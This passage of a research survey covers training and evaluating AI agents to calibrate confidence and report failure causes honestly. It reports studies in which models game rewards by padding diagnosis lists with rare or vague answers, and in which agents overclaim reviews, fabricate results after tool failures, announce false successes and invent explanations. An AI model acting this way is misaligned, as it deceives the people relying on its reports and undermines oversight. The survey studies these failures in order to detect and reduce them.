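| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a prompt to analyze uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and it helped far more than the prompt did. On unfamiliar datasets, training for correctness left the model worse calibrated than no training at all. RLCR roughly halved that error to 0.21, which is still large. The model could also contradict itself on those datasets. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question, the model's confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 1.

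### Rewarding a list of answers

RLCR still produces only one answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended it to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average Brier score, which they call the Multi-Brier score:

reward = number correct − (1/K) × sum of (qᵢ − correctᵢ)²

Suppose a model lists the three causes of the timeout, whose true probabilities are 0.5 for the edit and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two. If it reports these probabilities, its expected penalty is (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 3, or about 0.21. If it reports 1, 0 and 0, its expected penalty is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.33, where 0.5 is the chance that the edit isn't the cause.

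| Stated probabilities | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1/3 each | 0.22 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

The score strongly penalizes false certainty. But a model that gives every cause the same probability scores almost as well as one that gives the true probabilities, so training on this score does much less to teach a model which cause is more likely.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of patients' symptoms and histories. A diagnosis counts as correct if it is on the case's reference list of plausible illnesses. The team compared three answers given in one response with three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. Coverage in the table appears to be the average number of correct diagnoses per set of three, since the same measure exceeds 1 on their programming test.

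| Training | How the model gave three answers | Coverage | Accuracy of the top answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | Three responses | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| One answer, correctness only | Prompt for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Three answers, correctness only | One list | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| One answer, RLCR | Three responses | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 |
| One answer, RLCR | Prompt for a list | 0.49 | 0.32 | 703 |
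| Three answers, RLCR | One list | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |

Training for lists raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered the accuracy of the top answer from 0.50 to 0.42. With RLCR, coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.77 and top accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43. One likely reason is that a correct diagnosis earns the same credit whether it is listed first or third, so the model gains nothing directly by putting the best one first. But the single-answer model's top accuracy also fell to 0.42 when prompted for a list, so some of the loss may come from writing a list at all. On the programming test, however, training for several answers raised top accuracy from 0.29 to 0.49.

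On these medical cases, an agent that repairs the first cause on its list without testing it would do better with the single-answer model. The list may be more useful when the agent can check the alternatives quickly. For example, if reading a server's load takes a minute, listing the slow server second instead of first causes little delay, but if the server isn't on the list, the agent may never check it.

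### Can a prompt do the same?

Prompting a single-answer model for three diagnoses didn't match training in either comparison, and with RLCR, coverage was well below that of three separate responses. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, found a similar problem on 302 published medical cases. They showed models the diagnoses those models had already listed and asked for different ones. In seven of eight configurations, this found a smaller share of the reference diagnoses than the same number of independent attempts, with an average reduction of 7.9%.

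Their results also show that a model's ability to give one good answer is a poor predictor of its coverage. None of the five configurations with the most precise single attempts was among the five with the best coverage over five attempts. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, improved coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons across five kinds of task. Developers can therefore get some extra variety without retraining, although single attempts often became less accurate.

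*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) points out that a coverage reward provides no signal for a correct diagnosis that appears in none of the sampled responses. For example, if a model never mentions a slow server during training, no reward can make that answer more common. The method therefore also trains the model directly on the correct diagnoses it missed, which requires a complete list of the correct diagnoses.

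### How well calibrated are the lists?

Puri and colleagues also compared the confidence in the top answer with its accuracy. The table lists the ECE and then the Brier score. The trivia questions come from the same source as those in the RLCR experiment, with at least one relevant paragraph missing.

| Training | Medical cases | Trivia questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.55 |
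| One answer, RLCR | 0.02 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.51 |
| Three answers, RLCR | 0.01 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.38 |

On the medical cases, the trained model has learned how often its top diagnosis is right but very little about which ones are wrong. Its ECE of 0.01 is nearly perfect, but its Brier score of 0.24 is hardly better than the score of about 0.245 that a model that is right 43% of the time would get by stating 0.43 for every case. The single-answer RLCR model has the same weakness.

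Because the reference is a list of plausible illnesses, a confidence of 0.4 in tuberculosis means an estimated 40% chance that tuberculosis is on that list. A physician might instead read it as the chance that the patient has tuberculosis.

The trivia questions are more like a failed action, because each has one right answer and the evidence is incomplete. On these questions, the three-answer model was worse calibrated than the single-answer one (0.31 against 0.13). Puri and colleagues attributed this to the model making its three confidences add up to 1, even though the right answer was on its list less than 30% of the time. The rules allowed a lower total and the Brier penalty favored one, but training didn't correct the problem. In the timeout example, such a model would divide all the probability among the edit, the server and the test, leaving none for any other cause.

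### Training a model to oppose its first explanation

Li and colleagues found that models often changed their diagnosis when their role changed, and tried to remove this inconsistency through training. Their model, ReTAS, starts from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and diagnoses failures in three steps. It writes the explanation that its role suggests, then an argument against that explanation based on the evidence, and then a verdict that reconciles the two.

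The training cases are financial and database questions like those Li and colleagues used to test for this inconsistency, so the cause of each failure is known. Each case has a label recording whether the retrieved material was incomplete (an external cause), the answer was wrong despite complete material (an internal cause), or the answer was correct.

GPT-5.1 wrote two examples of the three-step reasoning for each question, one starting from the viewpoint of a defensive actor and the other from that of a critical reviewer. Both had to reach the same verdict. The actor might begin by blaming a missing table, then find the table among the retrieved material and conclude that the query was wrong. The verdict also determines whether to search again, revise the answer or confirm it.

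Li and colleagues first trained the model to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that gave a weight of 1 to the correct format, 2 to the correct cause and 4 to the correct answer to the original question. In the table below, a self-excusing change means that the model blamed an external cause when it was the actor and an internal cause when it was the reviewer.

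| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Financial questions: right cause | Self-excusing changes | Database questions: right cause | Self-excusing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.2% | n/a | 33.0% | n/a |
| Untrained, with an opposing role | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Untrained, with a three-step prompt | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Imitation only | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
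| ReTAS without the reward for the cause | 65.5% | 16.8% | 56.3% | 27.2% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

ReTAS scored 71.2% on the financial questions (the FinQA-TAS dataset). QwQ-32B, a model eight times its size that used two opposing roles, scored 54.9%. Most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing on the database questions.

Reinforcement learning produced worse diagnoses than imitation alone when it rewarded the model for answering the original question correctly but not for naming the right cause. Training a model to get the right answer can therefore make it worse at explaining failures, which is a good reason to reward the diagnosis separately.

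Adding only an opposing role had mixed results. It slightly lowered GLM-4.6's accuracy on both datasets but raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the database questions from 47.7% to 55.6%. In a simulated negotiation, a seller earned $157 in total without any reflection, $135 with an opposing reviewer, and $168 with a three-step prompt that also reconciled the two views. The model seems to need some way to reach a decision from the opposing views.

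Always choosing the most common label would give 42% accuracy on the financial test set. In the database set, 65% of the answers were correct, so if the score covers every case, labeling everything "correct" would beat ReTAS's 61.4%.

ReTAS also doesn't keep several causes open for long. It considers a second explanation, then commits to one label without a probability, and the reward for that label is again all or nothing. The labels also leave out double faults, since the cause counts as external whenever necessary material is missing, even if the model reasoned badly too.

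### Rewarding tests that separate the causes

An agent needs to choose tests as well as list causes. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do both in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. The model reads a patient's history and microscope findings, gives a ranked list of diseases, and requests further examinations. After seeing the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

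The model earns a bonus of 0.1 if the requested examinations can distinguish between the diseases on its list, according to a larger model that acts as judge. The rest of the reward depends on where the correct diagnosis appears. If it is in place i, the reward is:

e^(−i/τ) / sum of e^(−j/τ) over all places j on the list

The setting τ controls how much a longer list reduces the reward. Hua and colleagues used 0.8 for the first list and 1.5, which penalizes length more, once results were available. With τ = 0.8, a correct diagnosis scores 1 if it is the only disease listed. On a list of three, it scores 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third.

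This formula favors naming only the most likely cause. The rewards for the places on a list add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the causes' probabilities and can't exceed the highest of them. In the timeout example, listing all three causes in the right order earns 0.44 on average, while naming only the edit earns 0.5. The bonus for a discriminating test can reverse this. Listing the edit and the server earns about 0.46, or 0.56 if the agent also proposes a test that separates them.

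In practice, the model kept long lists. The researchers compared several versions of the reward on 386 cases:

| Reward | Correct diagnosis on the first list | Correct final diagnosis | Diseases on the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the diagnosis is anywhere on the list | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.7 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.3 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.4 |

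Changing the setting between stages kept most of the first list's breadth and gave the best final diagnoses. Differential diagnosis likewise requires a broad search followed by a narrow one.

The trained model's first list contained the correct diagnosis about as often as QwQ-32B's (64.8% against 63.6%), but its final diagnosis was right much less often (38.2% against 48.2%). Hua and colleagues think that ruling out diseases from test results requires more knowledge and stricter logic than the small model has. The main comparison doesn't include the same 7-billion-parameter model before training, so we can't tell from it how much of the performance came from the new rewards.

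The model also found ways to earn rewards without diagnosing well. It added rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and it used vague descriptions that matched many diseases. The researchers penalized diagnoses that contradicted basic facts, such as the patient's sex. To catch vagueness, they compared each diagnosis with the wrong alternatives named in the original case report and treated it as too broad if it matched most of them as well. A similar check would help with agents, since "a problem with the environment" fits a slow server, a full disk and a broken network equally well.

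### Where do the labels come from?

All of these rewards depend on knowing the right answer. Hua and colleagues took confirmed diagnoses from published pathology cases, but found only 959 suitable cases for training, and only 287 of those had real results for the further examinations. For the rest, they built a simulator that is given the true diagnosis. It reuses results from the case report where it can and otherwise generates plausible ones using a database that links diseases to test results. Its results were correct about 85% of the time, so a model trained on them will sometimes learn from misleading evidence.

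Agent developers have fewer confirmed diagnoses to draw on. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that labels for the faulty step are costly to collect and difficult to scale. They instead train only on successful trajectories and look for unusual steps in failed runs. But an unusual step may be harmless. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* notes that successful runs contain no information about which error was decisive, and reports better results from training on unlabeled failed runs.

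*AgenTracer* gets its labels by correcting steps in failed runs and planting faults in successful ones. For a failed run, a model that has seen the correct solution corrects one step at a time, starting from the first, and stops when a correction makes the run succeed. A later correction might also have worked, but the label records only the earliest. Training then rewards a model for naming that one step and the agent responsible for it. The method could label several causes if the search continued to the end of the run and recorded every correction that helped, but the extra reruns would add to the cost. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) already lists the cost of training as a drawback of such methods.

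Planted faults could also teach a model the wrong probabilities. Suppose developers create timeouts for training and cause half of them with a bad edit. A model trained with the Brier score will learn to give the edit a prior probability of about 0.5. If bad edits cause only a tenth of timeouts in real use, the model will give its edits far too high a probability, even though it is well calibrated on the training data. Developers would need to plant each fault about as often as it occurs in real records, or correct the model's probabilities afterward.

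### Has any of this worked on long agent runs?

The list experiments used single questions, and the pathology model went through at most a few rounds of evidence. Hua and colleagues used their simulator offline, so the model didn't practice whole investigations in which each result determined what it requested next. Li and colleagues leave long tasks to future work.

Some methods handle longer runs, but they train for something else or don't train the model's diagnosis at all. AgenTracer's 8-billion-parameter model reads long records of teams of agents, and its feedback improved the performance of existing teams by 4.8% to 14.2%. But it examines other agents' work, and it names one decisive step rather than several possible causes. *RESKILL* (2026) doesn't train the diagnosis, but its scaffold stores a weighted set of possible explanations between rounds of repair. In each round, it tests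 the repair that addresses the most heavily weighted explanations and updates the set if the task fails again.

The closest evidence about calibration comes from *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026). Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own attempts at simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward included a Brier score that compared this probability with the outcome. The agent made six attempts at each training task, and the outcomes served as labels, so nobody had to mark the mistakes.

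Across four versions of the reward, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. That share is lower than the success rate because failed attempts take more steps.

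The agent became better at recognizing hard tasks, even at the first step, but no better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. For the first three steps, the probability that a successful attempt had higher confidence than a failed one was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward, where 0.5 is chance. In a second environment, a set of text-based games, training improved this ability early in an attempt, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

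For diagnosis, the ability to tell a failing attempt from a successful one matters more than a sense of which tasks are hard. After a timeout, an agent has to work out what went wrong in that particular run. Without this ability, it has little basis for judging how likely each possible cause is, whether the edit, the server or the test.

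## How should an agent report uncertainty about its failure?

An agent that investigates a timeout but can't determine the cause still has to report what happened. Its report is most useful if it expresses less confidence when the diagnosis is weak, which is hard for physicians and has so far been hard for agents too.

### Physicians' confidence

Meyer, Payne and Meeks (2013), in *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, gave 118 US physicians four written cases, two easier and two much harder. The cases unfolded in stages, and after each stage the physicians named up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones right, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests.

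In a later experiment, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents wanted to consult another resource for 68% of their wrong diagnoses and 59% of their correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So physicians' requests for help may be a poor sign of which diagnoses need it.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reflection brings confidence closer to accuracy. Sixty-one final-year medical students in Brazil viewed 12 photographs of skin conditions. After a quick first diagnosis, 33 students went through deliberate reflection, while the other 28 did a word-search puzzle. All then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.

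| | Reflection | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, six easiest images | 77% | 60% |
| Confidence, six easiest images | 69% | 66% |
| Accuracy, six hardest images | 23% | 17% |
| Confidence, six hardest images | 59% | 52% |

Reflection made the students more accurate overall, though part of the gap in the table existed before they reflected. It did not significantly change their calibration, and writing down the evidence against a diagnosis did not make them doubt it more. On the hardest images, confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 35 percentage points in both groups. Some of that excess comes from the researchers using the students' own scores to decide which images were hardest.

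### How people react to an uncertain doctor

Some doctors worry that admitting uncertainty will alarm patients or make them lose trust. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation. The doctor expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis in only one of them. An estimated 64% of people preferred the uncertain doctor, even though that video raised their worry by 1.14 points on a 10-point scale. Their trust in the doctor did not change significantly.

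*Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer and Menon, 2018) reports a less favorable result from 71 parents, who each read one version of a case involving a child. Parents whose doctor was explicitly "not sure" trusted the doctor less, thought the doctor less competent and were less inclined to follow the advice. Parents did not react this way to doctors who gave a broad list of possible illnesses or named the most likely one.

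The two results are compatible. Cox's participants saw both doctors, so they could notice what the confident one had left out, while each parent saw only one. Both experiments used invented cases, and neither tested whether people made better decisions. The parents' reactions are a reason for an agent to name the causes it hasn't ruled out instead of just writing that it is unsure. But an agent shouldn't write a failure report to gain trust, because readers should trust a weak diagnosis less.

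Readers can misunderstand words for probability. *Sensitivity for multimorbidity* cites research in which 121 people translated such words into numbers. On average, they put "probable" at 0.68, "possible" at 0.51 and "improbable" at 0.12. If an agent thinks there is a 0.21 probability that a test is faulty and calls this "possible", the reader may think it more than twice as likely as the agent does. *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* notes that these expressions also vary in meaning between people and situations, which can cause misunderstandings among colleagues.

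### Agents' confidence in their work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model then read each patch and estimated the probability that it worked. This copy could explore the code but not run it. In another version, the prompt told the copy to look for bugs before estimating.

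| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Chance that a working patch got a higher estimate than a failing one | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| The same, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in the last two rows, so the models could barely tell good patches from bad ones. Looking for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth, at roughly twice the cost, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them almost equally for working and failing patches. Adjusting the original estimates to match past results gave a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. This corrects the average estimate but still doesn't identify the bad patches.

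The search for bugs sometimes found a specific one. One patch that failed had added a single line so that a library website would fetch a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the identifier from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

Confidence during a task is no more reliable. When a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 judged unfinished work, its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models rated their own chances of success after every tool call, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Confidence may have risen there and fallen in the other test because the Sonnet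 models were judging their own work, but the models and tasks also differed.

These estimates all concern whether a task will succeed. An agent could be well calibrated about success but badly calibrated about why a test timed out.

### Does the report match the trajectory?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the agents' records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. To study such claims in detail, they also collected 339 of them from conversations in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Most of these claims overstated what the agent had achieved, but 25 presented an unproven cause as fact.

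In one of those cases, an app played no sound. A delegated assessment suggested that a component might not be receiving audio from the parts connected to it. In the final report, this became a definite statement that the component "produces a stream that doesn't carry audio data", even though nothing in the record had isolated that component as the cause.

Unsupported causes made up 7% of the 339 claims, but they are probably more common than that, because the collection includes only claims that somebody challenged, and causes are harder to check than outcomes.

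Agents also misreport what they have examined. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

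This matters for a differential diagnosis because "I found no errors in the server log" is evidence against a slow server being the cause only if the agent read the log. A scaffold can check the trajectory to see whether it did, without knowing the true cause. Yang and colleagues' checker, FaithDetector, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a test, compared with 60% for GPT-6 Astra when given only a general request to find them.

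Some false reports begin with a fault that the agent never noticed. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7% of cases and reported the failure honestly in 82%. Agents that fabricated had mostly accepted bad data the first time. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for not having one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state cut this rate about tenfold.

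In other cases the agent had information showing that it had failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a log that contains the line "Dose found: None", followed by a confident answer that no source supported. A clearer error message would not help there, because the message was already clear.

### Confessions

Rewarding a model only for solving tasks leaves its honesty about failure largely to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, changing only the random seed. Across the runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

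OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty directly. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a separate report in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

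In one example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts are wrong, and these labels might fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model reports that it did not meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model broke instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

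Nearly all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This suggests that few involved deliberate concealment. But confessions can still miss wrong diagnoses, because an agent that wrongly blames a slow server usually believes what it writes. We therefore can't use the 4.4% figure to estimate how often a confession would reveal a wrong diagnosis.

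The list of uncertainties comes closer to what a failure report needs. An agent could write there that it blamed the server without checking the server's load. OpenAI rewards reports for covering uncertainties, but its published miss rate includes only broken instructions. Developers could extend the method by rewarding an agent for separating what it observed from what it inferred, since the trajectory shows which is which.

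Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of honesty are related. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes also became more likely to admit hidden aims. Failure reports would require the reverse effect, in which learning to admit misconduct makes a model more likely to recognize its honest mistakes.

Confessions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to traits such as self-promotion on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An agent that learns to confess too readily might blame itself for a timeout that the server caused.

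### Uncertain, mistaken or made up afterward

A poor explanation of a failure can be poor in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| The explanation is | Example after the timeout | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | The agent thinks the server was slow but hasn't checked its load | Stating the probability and running the test |
| Wrong but sincere | The agent clears its edit after a rerun, unaware that it undid only part of it | New evidence, or a check by someone else |
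| Composed after the fact | The agent says it blamed the server because of a log entry that played no part in its decision | Removing the entry and seeing whether the agent still blames the server |

In the last example, the server may really have been slow, so the agent's diagnosis could be right even though its account of how it reached that diagnosis is false. A false account does the most harm when the agent's own reasoning caused the failure, because developers would correct a step that made no difference. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. If the car writes "no obstacles ahead" in its reasoning, engineers will look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

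Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. Convincing explanations are often unfaithful. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had invented a plausible derivation for an answer it was given. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that models' stated reasons omitted some factors that had substantially changed their decisions.

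*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a medical study in which only about 10% of written reasoning steps individually affected the answer. Deleting steps improved the model's predictions about as often as it harmed them. The study may understate how much the written reasoning matters, because when two steps make the same point, deleting only one of them can leave the answer unchanged.

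An omission doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Many experiments plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it after switching to the hinted answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that written reasoning influences the answer more when the problem demands more computation, and in models trained to reason. An agent's notes during a long investigation may therefore be more informative than a justification it writes at the end.

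A developer can test an agent's stated reason for a diagnosis much as the agent tests a cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates explanations through counterfactual experiments, which change the input and check whether the behavior changes too. For the timeout, the developer would restore the agent's state from just before its diagnosis, remove the log entry it cited and run it several times from that point. This is too much work to do for every failure, so in most reports the agent should give the evidence for the cause and leave out speculation about its own thinking.

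### A sample report

Suppose the agent has undone its edit, the tests have timed out again, and it has no access to a second server. Using the probabilities from the worked example, with a few invented details, it could write:

> The tests still time out, and I have not established why. My edit is not in the main version. I need access to a second server to narrow down the cause. The most likely cause is a slow server (62%), because the timeout persisted after I undid my edit. I have found no evidence against this so far, but I have not read the server's load. A faulty test (21%) would also explain both timeouts, but faulty tests have caused fewer timeouts here than slow servers. My edit (6%) was the last change before the first timeout, but the second timeout is evidence against it unless I undid the edit incompletely. The remaining 11% is for a cause I have not thought of. I have not yet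 run the same copy of the program on the second server. A pass there would raise the probability of a slow server to about 87%, while a timeout would make a faulty test the leading cause, at about 52%. Until then, I will keep the edit on a separate branch, and I will not change the test or raise the time limit.

The last two percentages assume that the probability of a timeout on the second server is 0.1 if the first server is to blame, 0.9 if the test is faulty, 0.95 if part of the edit remains and 0.5 if the cause is unlisted. The agent may estimate these probabilities poorly. If developers keep records of confirmed causes, the scaffold could add how often the agent's past diagnoses at about 62% were right.

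The report puts each observation next to the cause it supports, so a reader who disagrees with the 62% estimate can still use the evidence. The agent also discloses that it hasn't read the server's load. If it can read the load itself, it should do so before writing the report.

### The costs of saying more

This report takes perhaps a minute to read, which is too long for a simple failure such as a missing bracket. The agent could write a full report only when a failure remains unexplained and its possible causes call for different repairs, and write one line otherwise. Bad reports also take time. Yang and colleagues found that after users challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Nobody seems to have tested whether a report like the one above would prevent enough of these exchanges to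 be worth reading.

Some readers will stop after the first line, so the sample begins with the status and what the agent needs. If it began with "slow server, 62%", a hurried reader might remember only the server. A confession is also easy to miss, because it is a separate output that users won't see unless the scaffold displays it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents in simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks falsely announced success in nearly half of their failures. Language models that judged the conversations tended to take confident closing words as evidence that the task was complete. In the telecom setting, where a simulated customer could check the result, the share of false successes was only 3%. The tasks differed in other ways, but this suggests that a status line should come from a check of the system where possible, not from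 the agent's summary.

An agent can also hedge out of habit. If it ends every report with "other causes are possible," the sentence is true but uninformative, and readers will learn to skip it. Prompts that call for caution can encourage this. For example, telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates for good and bad patches alike. Developers can detect the habit by comparing reports with the causes that engineers later confirm. If diagnoses stated at 60% prove right as often as those stated at 90%, the percentages don't help the reader decide which diagnoses to check.
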